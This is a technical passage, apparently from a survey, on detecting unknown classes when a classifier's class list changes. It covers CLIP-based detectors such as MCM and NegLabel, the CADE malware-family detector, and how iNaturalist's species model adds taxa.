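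$$s_c(x) = \frac{h(x)\cdot u_c}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert u_c\rVert}$$

The classifier chooses the class name most similar to the image. Adding a class means computing one more text vector, which requires no photographs and leaves the existing vectors unchanged.

### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which applies the maximum softmax probability to these similarities:

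$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 by default. CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the exponentials are all nearly equal and the score is only slightly above $1/K$. The score is approximately $e^{s_{\max}-\bar s}/K$, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity and $\bar s$ is the average, so MCM measures how far the best match is above the average.

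MCM works better than using the highest similarity alone. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known list, its average FPR95 over four sets of unknown images was 42.7%, compared with 69.1% without the softmax. In ordinary classifiers, softmax often makes detection worse.

In the following made-up example, the list starts with airplane, cat and truck, and the developer then adds "dog".

| Photograph | Airplane | Cat | Truck | Dog | Score with three names | Score with four names |
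|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.364 | 0.271 |
| Dog | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.350 | 0.271 |
| House number | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.338 | 0.254 |

With three names and a threshold of 0.36, the detector accepts the cat and rejects the dog and the house number. When the developer adds a fourth name, for the dog, and keeps the same threshold, the detector rejects all three. Multiplying the threshold by 3/4, the ratio of the old number of names to the new one, lowers it to 0.27, and the detector then accepts the cat and the dog and rejects the house number.

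In 2022, MCM reached an average AUROC of 91.5% on ImageNet with a larger version of CLIP and no training on the known classes, compared with 90.1% for MOS, which requires training. When Ming and colleagues trained a new final layer on the same CLIP features, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 84.1%, and FPR95 fell from 38.2% to 29.4% with the energy score. To get those gains, a developer needs labelled images and has to refit the layer for each new class.

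### NegLabel

MCM compares an image only with the names of known classes, although CLIP can compare it with any word. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents NegLabel, which also compares each image with 10,000 "negative" words. It accepts the image if the known names fit it better than the negative words do.

Jiang and colleagues take candidates for the negative words from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a database of English words. For each candidate, they compute the distance to every known class name, which is the negative cosine similarity between the two text vectors. They then take the 5th percentile of these distances, which for 1,000 classes is roughly the distance to the 50th-nearest name. They keep the 10,000 candidates with the largest 5th-percentile distances as the negative words.

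If $s_j^-(x)$ is the similarity to negative word $j$ and $M$ is the number of negative words, the score is

$$S_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{s_c(x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s_j^-(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is 0.01, so a difference of 0.03 in similarity changes a term by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. The numerator sums over all the known classes, so ambiguity between two of them doesn't lower the score. For example, a photograph that could show a husky or a malamute still counts as known if both are on the list. Jiang and colleagues also divide the words into 100 groups, compute a score with each group and average the results, which limits the effect of any one word that happens to match a known image.

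They explain the benefit of many words with a simple model. Suppose each negative word independently matches a known image with probability 1% and an unknown one with probability 2%. With 100 words, the expected match counts are 1 and 2, with standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.4, so the two kinds of image overlap heavily. With 10,000 words, the expected counts are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so they overlap very little. Real words are not independent, and those further down the ranking are closer to the known classes. Detection was best with 10,000 words and worse with 50,000.

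On the same ImageNet test, NegLabel had an AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR95 of 25.4%, against 90.8% and 43.9% for MCM in the same comparison. Much of the gain came simply from having many words, since 10,000 randomly chosen ones gave an AUROC of 92.0% and an FPR95 of 34.7%. NegLabel's FPR95 varied a lot between datasets, with 1.9% for the plants in iNaturalist and 43.6% for textures.

### When the new class is already a negative word

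Suppose a developer wants to add "orchid" to the known classes "airplane", "cat" and "truck", and "orchid" is one of the negative words. In the group containing "orchid", a photograph of an orchid has a similarity of 0.30 to "orchid", 0.27 to the negative word "flower" and at most 0.16 to everything else. The group's score is close to 0, which is correct while orchids are unknown.

If the developer adds the name but leaves the negative word in place, the same term appears once in the numerator and twice in the denominator. The score is then

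$$\frac{1}{1+1+e^{-3}} = 0.49$$

and no orchid, however typical, can score above one half in this group. Removing the negative word raises the score to $1/(1+e^{-3}) = 0.95$.

Also removing "flower" and all other flower names would raise the score almost to 1, but would make the detector accept other flowers as orchids. A photograph of a rose might have similarities of 0.30 to "rose", 0.28 to "flower" and 0.25 to "orchid". It scores 0.006 when "rose" and "flower" are among the negative words, but above 0.99 when they are removed, so it is then accepted. The developer should remove the name of the new class and its synonyms but keep the names of similar classes that are still unknown.

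Running the word selection again may not remove "orchid". With a list of 1,000 names, one additional name hardly affects the 5th percentile of the distances, even if the word and the name are identical. The published algorithm has no step that deletes class names from the candidates, so the developer should check for them. The developer could also use the distance to the nearest name instead of the 5th percentile, which puts every class name at the bottom of the ranking. In the ImageNet test, this change lowered AUROC only from 94.2% to 94.0%.

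With 100 groups, forgetting to remove one word does little harm. If the other 99 groups contain nothing like an orchid, the average score is still 0.995. A broad new class is a bigger problem. If the developer adds "flower" and leaves "orchid" among the negative words, the orchid photograph scores only 0.05 in that group, and the names of other flowers may lower its score in many other groups. The plant names that help NegLabel reject iNaturalist images would also lower the scores of images from a new class of plants.

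A developer who retires the class "car" can delete it from the known names and make it a negative word, so that images of cars match "car" better than "truck". The word has to be in every group to have a real effect, because the score is averaged over groups and a word in one group can lower the average by at most 0.01.

### A finite list is still a closed list

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that CLIP-based classifiers still face unknown classes, even though CLIP learned from a very wide range of images. Such a classifier can only assign names from a given list, which they call the query set. If the list lacks "dog", the classifier gives a dog some other name, even if CLIP has learned from millions of captioned images of dogs.

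In one experiment, each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images was tested twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the image's own class removed. Every possible answer in the second test is wrong, so the detector should reject the image. Removing the name is the reverse of adding a single class, and it changes the image from known to unknown without changing the network.

Using the softmax score, CLIP had an AUROC of 79.7%. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first test, 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct. CLIP had labelled 31,023 images correctly in the first test, so the detector also accepted about 34,000 (69%) of the 50,000 images whose names were missing. The best of the six models, LanguageBind, accepted about 62%. These results are much worse than MCM's on ImageNet, mainly because the unknown images are harder to distinguish from the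 classes still on the list, as with a husky when "husky" is missing but "malamute" is listed.

Miller and colleagues lengthened the list of classes by adding WordNet classes that were related to ImageNet classes, though not too closely. As the list grew, both accuracy and the ability to reject missing classes declined, which is evidence against listing every noun. NegLabel's results don't contradict this, because NegLabel never assigns a negative word as a label and chooses negative words far from the known classes.

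They also tried adding negative queries to the list of class names. An image that matches a negative query best is labelled "unknown". Some of these queries were random strings such as "braxl". Without them, the model ImageBind gave a wrong class name to all 50,000 images whose class names were missing from the list. With 2,500 random strings, that number fell to 22,872, but accuracy on known classes also fell, from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some images of known classes matched the strings best. With CLIP, the same number of strings led to only 30% of the images with missing names being labelled "unknown", and accuracy on known classes fell from 62.1% to 57.3%.

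### Does it matter, if changing the list is cheap?

Every list of class names is closed, but it is easy to extend. When an unfamiliar class appears, someone can add its name, and the classifier can use it immediately. This is an advantage over the incremental learners in the last three sections, which need training images and may forget old classes. But someone first has to notice the new class, and in the test above the detector accepted most images of missing classes under a wrong name.

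The reply also assumes that CLIP has learned what the name refers to. A part number or the name of a new product may not have appeared in any training caption, but the text encoder still turns it into a vector. The random strings show that unrelated images can lie close to such a vector. Phrasing affects detection even for ordinary words. Changing NegLabel's prompt for every word from the form "A photo of a dog." to "The nice dog." raised AUROC on ImageNet from 91.3% to 94.2%. A developer should therefore test a new name on some photographs of the class, even though adding the name doesn't require any.

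Fine-grained classes are also difficult for these detectors. With 200 bird species as the known classes, MCM had an FPR95 of only 7.1%, but the unknown images showed plants, scenes and textures, so this is weak evidence that it would reject another species of bird. In a harder test, the known classes were 100 random ImageNet classes and the unknown ones were ten others, including a cat, a dog and a frog. MCM accepted 60.0% of the unknown images and NegLabel 40.2%. NegLabel's selection rule favours words far from the known classes, so it may leave out the names most useful for detecting unknown classes similar to them.

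Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers add the names of likely unknown classes by hand. But in a test on ImageNet, the detector still accepted 14.7% of the unknown images, even with the true names of all the unknown classes as negative words.

The threshold may be the easiest thing to get wrong. In one of the MCM experiments, with 100 known classes, Ming and colleagues estimated the threshold at about 0.011. If all similarities lie between 0.1 and 0.3, the highest possible score with $K$ names is

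$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-0.2}}$$

This is 0.0122 with 100 names but just below 0.011 with 111, so adding eleven names without changing the threshold would make the detector reject every image. Scaling the threshold by the number of names, as in the dog example, corrects most of the problem.

With NegLabel, by contrast, adding known classes can only raise the score, because each new name adds to the numerator and each negative word removed shrinks the denominator. At a fixed threshold, the detector therefore accepts more images after every addition, including some from classes that are still unknown. Although neither method needs training images, a developer needs images of the known classes to choose a suitable threshold for either one.

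### Absent from the list or absent from pre-training

Ming and colleagues define an unknown class as one that is missing from the current list, whether or not CLIP encountered it in pre-training. The two kinds of absence lead to different problems:

| | Name on the list | Name not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Class common in pre-training | The detector should accept it, and the name usually works | The detector should reject it, and adding the name would usually be enough |
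| Class absent from pre-training | The detector should accept it, but the name may not match the images | The detector should reject it, and adding the name may not help |

Most of the tests above cover the top row. ImageNet classes are mostly common animals and objects, and CLIP probably learned from captions that named them. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, CLIP labeled 62% of the images correctly when their class names were on the list, so only the missing name kept it from labeling those images correctly.

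The tests may therefore overstate how well these detectors handle classes that appeared after pre-training. NegLabel benefits when WordNet contains a word for the unknown class and CLIP has learned what that class looks like. A new device might match a general word such as "gadget", or it might match a known class better. Measuring this would require images of things that didn't exist when CLIP was trained.

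### Lists that grow over time

Results for lists of different lengths give some idea of what happens to a frozen model as its list grows. The table shows the average FPR95 on the same four sets of unknown images:

| Known ImageNet classes | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 42.7% | 25.4% |

The lists of 10 and 20 classes are hand-picked and don't overlap, so the second doesn't extend the first. The 100 classes are a random sample of the 1,000, which makes the last two rows the best comparison. Adding 900 names raised FPR95 by 10 points for MCM and nearly 13 for NegLabel, although no image feature changed. Freezing the network prevents forgetting, but a longer list still leaves less separation between known and unknown classes. Some of the increase may also come from the test images of the added classes, which may be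 harder to recognise. Each row has its own threshold, so the table doesn't show how a detector would perform if it kept its old threshold after the list grew.

More recent methods also depend on the current list of known classes. *NegAS* (2026), which detects unknown objects within images, uses a language model to generate candidate negative words and ranks them by their lowest similarity to any known class. Taken literally, this rule could keep "kitten" as a negative word for a list with "cat" and "truck", because "kitten" has low similarity to "truck". *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticises existing selection rules as heuristic and proposes a correction for the bias in the chosen words. Whichever rule developers use, they need to recheck the negative words whenever the list changes.

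*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) presents a CLIP-based detector for images whose appearance shifts gradually over time. The detector updates, at every step, its record of what each class looks like, but the list of classes and the threshold stay fixed.

Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, study a sequence of environments, each with its own class names. They prove that if a detector pools all the names so far and scores each input by its highest similarity to any of them, its false acceptances at a fixed threshold never decrease as names are added. As with the maximum logit, adding classes can't lower the highest score.

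However, their definition of a false acceptance doesn't fit a growing classifier, which should still accept images of its old classes. They count images from past environments as unknown even though those classes' names are still in the pool. The theorem also gives a minimum rate of such acceptances, $(m-\ell)/(1-\ell)$, where $m$ is the average similarity between a past environment's images and their best-matching names from that environment, and $\ell$ is the threshold. With typical CLIP values of $m = 0.30$ and $\ell = 0.26$, the minimum is only about 5%.

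Sekeh and Wisell also propose a score that compares an image with the current names and, separately, with those of an earlier environment. They prove that it accepts no more unknown images than MCM does at an adjusted threshold. The proof doesn't cover how many known images each detector accepts, so it doesn't show which is better. An experiment could settle this by adding names in steps and measuring both kinds of error after each step, with the old threshold and a new one.

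## Malware families and wildlife species: deployed classifiers whose classes keep changing

A developer can add a class to a CLIP-based detector by typing its name, but somebody first has to notice the class and name it. Malware analysts and naturalists do this regularly. CADE, the malware system described below, is a research prototype that its developers tested on a security company's data. iNaturalist, a website and app for recording wild species, is in daily use, and more than four million accounts have contributed observations to it (iNaturalist, 2026).

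### New families and changed families

Security analysts sort malicious programs into families, which *MADAR* (2025) describes as groups of programs that share much of their code and behave similarly. Attackers keep creating new families and modifying old ones, partly to get past existing defences.

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) treats new and changed malware families as separate problems. A new family needs a new class, while a changed family needs fresh examples of an existing class. This is roughly the difference between semantic and covariate shift. Both kinds of program can look unlike the training data, so a detector may flag either, and an analyst has to find out which it is.

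Whether a new malware family counts as an unknown class also depends on the classifier's labels. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) notes that a classifier that only separates malware from harmless software keeps the same two labels however the malware changes. A program from a new family already has a correct label in that classifier, but it is an unknown-class input to one that names families.

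### How CADE works

CADE uses a second network, separate from the classifier, to measure how far a program is from each known family. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. In the Android experiments, it compresses 1,340 features, such as the permissions an app requests, into seven numbers. If $x$ is a program, $\hat x$ its reconstruction and $d_{ij}$ the distance between the compressed versions of programs $i$ and $j$, the training loss is

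$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\right]$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 0 if two programs belong to the same family and 1 otherwise. The second part pulls members of a family together and pushes different families apart until they are at least $m$ units apart. With $m = 10$, the value used in the experiments, two programs 4 units apart add 16 to the bracket if they belong to the same family and 36 if they don't.

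After training, CADE computes the centre of each family and the distance from each training sample to its family's centre. Some families vary more than others, so each needs its own cut-off. Let $\tilde d_i$ be the median distance for family $i$. CADE measures the spread with the median absolute deviation:

$$\text{MAD}_i = 1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\,\big|d_i^{(j)}-\tilde d_i\big|, \qquad S(x) = -\min_i \frac{|d_i(x)-\tilde d_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

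It flags a program if $S(x)$ is below −3.5, which means that the program is an outlier for every known family. (Yang and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

Medians keep a few odd training samples from distorting the cut-off. Suppose five samples lie at distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0 from their centre. The median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.148, so CADE accepts distances up to 1.52. A rule based on the mean plus 3.5 standard deviations would accept distances up to about 7.4. Taken literally, CADE's formula also flags a program exactly at the centre, because its distance of 0 is far from the median of 1.0. This probably does little harm, since CADE ranks flagged programs by distance to the nearest centre and would put that one last.

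*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) criticises the use of a separate network because that network can miss patterns the classifier relies on. But keeping the network separate lets a security team add CADE without changing a classifier already in use.

### Tests with one family left out

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 Android programs from eight malware families in the Drebin collection. They left each family out of training in turn and checked whether CADE flagged it. They split the data by date so that the training programs were older than the test programs. For a second test, they used a dataset of normal network traffic and three kinds of attack, leaving out each kind of attack in turn. The tests simulate an analyst who works down the ranked list. In calculating precision and recall, they counted samples of the new class as positives.

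| Detector | Android: precision | Android: recall | Network: precision | Network: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without family labels | 63% | 88% | 61% | 99% |
| Transcend | 76% | 90% | 64% | 67% |
| CADE | 96% | 96% | 98% | 93% |

The labels clearly helped, since the ordinary autoencoder had the same number of layers and output dimensions. The comparison with Transcend is less conclusive. Transcend compares a program with earlier members of a family using a dissimilarity measure that the developer chooses, and Yang and colleagues chose the negative softmax probability. They also left out other OOD detectors, saying that these need auxiliary outliers or changes to the classifier. But the maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance need neither, so the experiments don't show whether CADE is better than those simpler scores.

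Precision depends on how common unknown inputs are, and even the smallest left-out family made up about a sixth of the test samples. At that share, a detector with CADE's 96% precision and recall would flag about 0.8% of programs from known families. If only 1% of incoming programs belonged to a new family, and recall and the 0.8% false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 54%.

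CADE did worst when the left-out family was FakeInstaller. Precision was down to 82% by the time the analyst had found every FakeInstaller sample. Many of the false alarms came from two known families, GingerMaster and Plankton, which had few training samples before the split date and many later variants. These false alarms count as mistakes in the test, but Yang and colleagues point out that an analyst might still want to look at these samples.

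The researchers also tested CADE on malware that had changed. A classifier trained on Drebin to separate malicious from harmless apps had an F-measure of 0.99 on its training data but only 0.70 on a slightly newer collection. Retraining it with 100 of the newer apps, selected by CADE and then labelled, raised the F-measure to 0.91, compared with 0.71 when Transcend selected the 100 apps. CADE is useful for both problems, but an analyst can't tell from its score which one a flagged program represents.

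Any cut-off between 2.0 and 3.5 gave nearly the same results, but the margin $m$ mattered more. On the network data, the average F-measure was 0.96 with $m = 10$, 0.77 with $m = 15$ and 0.98 with $m = 20$. A developer can check such a setting by holding out some known families, but may have to repeat the check when new families are added.

### Explanations for analysts

To help with the decision, CADE lists the features that distinguish a flagged program from its nearest family. It searches for a small set of features whose replacement moves the program as close to the family's centre as possible. The replacement values come from the training sample closest to that centre.

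For programs from the left-out family FakeDoc, replacing an average of 45 of the 1,340 features reduced the distance from 5.36 to 0.07. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen features gave a distance of 5.42. In one example, the nearest known family was GingerMaster, and many of the selected features concerned reading, writing and sending text messages, which fits published reports that FakeDoc signs its victims up for paid services by text message. That list would give an analyst a reason to suspect a new family rather than a variant of GingerMaster.

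The method worked less well on one type of network attack. It reduced the average distance from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.4% of the altered samples fell inside the accepted region, compared with 97.6% for FakeDoc. Yang and colleagues judged the explanations by these distances and by their own reading of the selected features, so the results don't show how much time an analyst would save.

### The test on a company's malware

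Yang and colleagues then tested CADE on 20,613 Windows programs from 395 families, supplied by the security company Blue Hexagon, where two of the researchers worked. The training data covered August 2019 to January 2020, and the test data covered the following month. They trained CADE on the 5, 10 or 15 largest families and treated all the others as new.

| Known families | Precision | Recall | F-measure | New families found |
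|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 98% | 0.97 | 161 of 165 |
| 10 | 96% | 94% | 0.95 | 153 of 160 |
| 15 | 95% | 80% | 0.87 | 140 of 155 |

Each step moved five malware families from unknown to known, and detection of the remaining unknown families got worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to later variants of the known families. As the number of known families grew, more of these variants were farther from the known centres than the new families were. An analyst checking the farthest samples first would therefore reach some of these variants before finding all the new malware.

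The test is more realistic than the one with eight Android families, but it has two limits. The researchers counted a family as new if it wasn't among the largest, even if the company had already named it, so the results concern unlisted families rather than families that had just appeared. They also trained the classifier on at most 15 of the 395 families, because each family needed enough samples for accurate training, and the smallest of the 15 had at least 298. The researchers call this an initial test and write that it led to interest in deploying CADE, which doesn't establish that it was deployed.

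### Adding the new family

CADE finds candidates for new classes but doesn't add them. It puts all flagged programs into one list, although they may come from several new families. Yang and colleagues suggest grouping them so that analysts can inspect a few from each group. *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder* (2025) combines a similar network with DBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

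*FARM* (2026) then updates the classifier in two stages. When flagged programs form a compact group, the system averages the compressed features of a few labelled examples and uses the result as a prototype for the new family, much as Nearest Non-Outlier adds a class. Once it has assigned enough further programs to the prototype, it retrains the network on the old and new data together and replaces the prototype with a centre computed from the new features. The first stage adds the family quickly, and the second corrects for features that were not trained to separate it from the others. But programs assigned to the prototype by mistake also enter the training data unless somebody removes them.

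*McNdroid* (2026) compares retraining on all the data with updates that use less of it. Its classifier starts with the 50 largest of 100 Android malware families, or a similar selection, and learns five more at a time. Each update trains on the new families alone, on the new families plus some replayed old samples, or on all the data so far. The paper finds that adding families is harder than adapting to changes in the data when the labels stay fixed, and requires better control of forgetting.

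*FDM* (2026) adds malware families one at a time, from 14 to 24, to classifiers that treat each program's bytes as a greyscale image. It recommends convolutional networks because their accuracy declined gradually. The paper measures forgetting by subtracting the final accuracy from the best accuracy before any families were added. As with full retraining on CIFAR-100, part of that drop may come from having more classes to confuse. Both experiments measure accuracy on families already learned, but not how well the classifiers reject families they haven't learned yet.

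### How a species gets onto iNaturalist's list

People upload photographs to iNaturalist, and other users help identify them. Each record of an organism at one place and time is called an observation and can include several photographs. An image model also suggests names. Its classes are taxa, or named groups such as species, genera and families.

According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, a species needs at least 100 photographs and 60 observations to be included in the model. Training uses no more than five photographs per observation, so one person can't qualify a species with a single long series. iNaturalist sets aside some photographs for validation and testing, and these need an identification supported by the community, so a species can meet both minimums and still miss a release. If no species in a genus or family qualifies, iNaturalist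 may train the model on the whole genus or family instead.

iNaturalist tries to release a new model every month. Version 2.27, from 7 January 2026, had 112,613 taxa, up from 111,435 in the previous version and 55,000 in 2022, as staff member loarie (2026) wrote in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*. A release in October 2025 added over 1,500 taxa, and iNaturalist released further models in May and July 2026.

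Taxa on the list can also be replaced or removed. In iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model including 4,717 new taxa* (2022), another 907 taxa replaced broader ones, such as species replacing their genus. Taxa can leave the list when scientists revise a classification or users correct mistakes. In *Once something is incorrectly in the CV model, there's no removing it*, a forum user describes moving about 10,000 observations of a millipede species to a broader group because people could rarely tell it from a close relative. The species then failed the eligibility check at the next retraining.

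Scientists may also split a species after one model release and before the next. This happened to the freshwater mussel *Unio crassus* after iNaturalist had exported its training data. The model still treated all the mussels as one class and couldn't tell the new species apart, but the website began to suggest them too. A user reported this as a bug in *Species split from a taxon in the CV model*, since one of the suggested species had only a single observation. According to a reply in the same discussion, the system was working as designed.

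### What users see when a species is missing

iNaturalist's public descriptions of the model don't mention a separate detector for unlisted species. The system relies instead on broader categories, location and people. iNaturalist's *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly* tells users that their species may not yet be among the possible suggestions, and each species page shows whether the species is included or pending.

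An older iNaturalist post, *Vision Model Updates*, counts a suggestion as correct if it names the right taxon or a group that contains it, so a broader suggestion can be correct even if the species is missing from the model's list. The post also has an "Unable to determine" category for photographs where the model wasn't confident enough to suggest anything. This is a form of rejection, but it depends on confidence among the listed taxa, which can be high when a missing species closely resembles a listed one.

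The risk is greatest when a genus has only one or two species on the list. If no species qualifies for the list, the genus itself may be a class, which is a correct label for every species in it. Once one species is listed, the model may assign its name to the others. Before the September 2022 release, the list had two of the three species in one genus of crabs, so a photograph of the third could easily get the wrong species name. Users in *Seeking some insight on CV update frequency and how it works* describe such genera as a major source of self-reinforcing errors. People accept the wrong suggestion, and their observations can then become training data, because iNaturalist doesn't require every training photograph to have a confirmed identification.

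A second model, the Geomodel, removes some wrong suggestions by predicting which species are likely at a given place. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* reports that combining the two models can raise accuracy by as much as 20%. But iNaturalist trains the Geomodel on the same taxa as the image model, so it has no prediction for a species missing from that set. For a photo of such a species, it can only make lookalikes that live elsewhere less likely. A relative that is in the set and lives in the same area remains a plausible suggestion.

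iNaturalist also has a tool that staff call the "Anomaly Detector". Despite its name, it doesn't look for unknown species. As iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* explains, it ranks observations of a species by how unusual their locations are. An observation far outside the normal range could be a missing species under the wrong name, but it could also be a correct record of a species that is spreading.

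iNaturalist users find species that no model could name because scientists have not yet described them. In 2019, a biology student uploaded a photograph of an orchid from the Colombian mountains. Another user suggested that they describe it as a new species, and they eventually did so with the help of an orchid specialist. At least seven other users had also photographed it. In December 2025, iNaturalist began a trial of provisional names for undescribed fungi that DNA evidence separates from known species. Users can now gather observations of these fungi under a provisional name before a scientific one exists.

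### Labels, delays and checks

Volunteers label iNaturalist's photographs, while specialists and antivirus programs label malware. Both sets of labels contain errors, and malware labels can be particularly confusing. Yang and colleagues left one Android family out of their experiments because antivirus programs disagreed about whether its samples belonged to FakeInstaller. In another malware collection, they found 8,417 samples assigned to a nonexistent family called "high", a name that software had wrongly extracted from the phrase "Malicious (High Confidence)". A detector trained on those labels would have learned a centre for that family.

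A new species cannot become a class in iNaturalist's model until people have uploaded and identified enough photographs of it, which can take years for a rare species. It must then wait for the next data export and the model trained on it. The January 2026 model used data exported on 16 November, 52 days earlier. If exports are a month apart, a species that qualifies just after one of them may wait almost three months. The phone app's live suggestions take longer still, because they come from a smaller model on the phone. That model went from version 2.20 directly to 2.30 in July 2026, so a species added to the website's model in January remained an unknown class on the phone for about six months.

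The delay before a new malware family gets its own class depends on how quickly an analyst examines the flagged programs and how many examples the classifier needs. FARM's prototypes need only a few examples, while the smallest family in the Blue Hexagon training data had 298. Yang and colleagues don't report how long the delay would have been at Blue Hexagon.

iNaturalist keeps its old photographs, which makes full updates much easier. Each month it starts from a shared base model and fine-tunes it on up to 1,000 photographs per taxon, choosing a new selection for the most common ones. iNaturalist's *A new Computer Vision Model (v2.1) including 1,770 new taxa* describes successive releases as derived from the same base, not from one another. Old classes are therefore part of every training run, and the model doesn't learn its classes in sequence. This is close to the full retraining that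 makes a fixed list a reasonable assumption between releases. CADE's developers would also need the old samples to retrain the autoencoder, since every centre and MAD depends on its compressed features.

Before a release, iNaturalist's staff compare the new model with the old one on 1,000 random observations from each of several groups and regions, using identifications that the community has confirmed. Two models trained on different photographs of the same taxa differed in accuracy by less than 2%, so changes smaller than that between releases may come only from the choice of photographs. Average accuracy has stayed about the same while the model has gained roughly 1,000 taxa a month.

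That average barely reflects performance on the newest species, because common ones dominate a random sample. The western honey bee alone has more than 400,000 observations, while a thousand new species with 100 observations each would have 100,000 in total. The accuracy and release posts also don't report how often photographs of missing species get a wrong species name, the confidence cut-off for suggesting a species, or whether anyone checks that cut-off after an update. CADE had no release after which to check its cut-off.

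iNaturalist already has the material to measure this. Just before an update, photographs of the species about to join the list are unknown-class inputs with confirmed names. Staff could run the old model on them and count how often it confidently suggests the wrong species. They could then run the new model on the photographs that it didn't use for training, and see how many it now labels correctly. Species too rare to qualify would need a separate test, and those are the ones that stay unknown longest.
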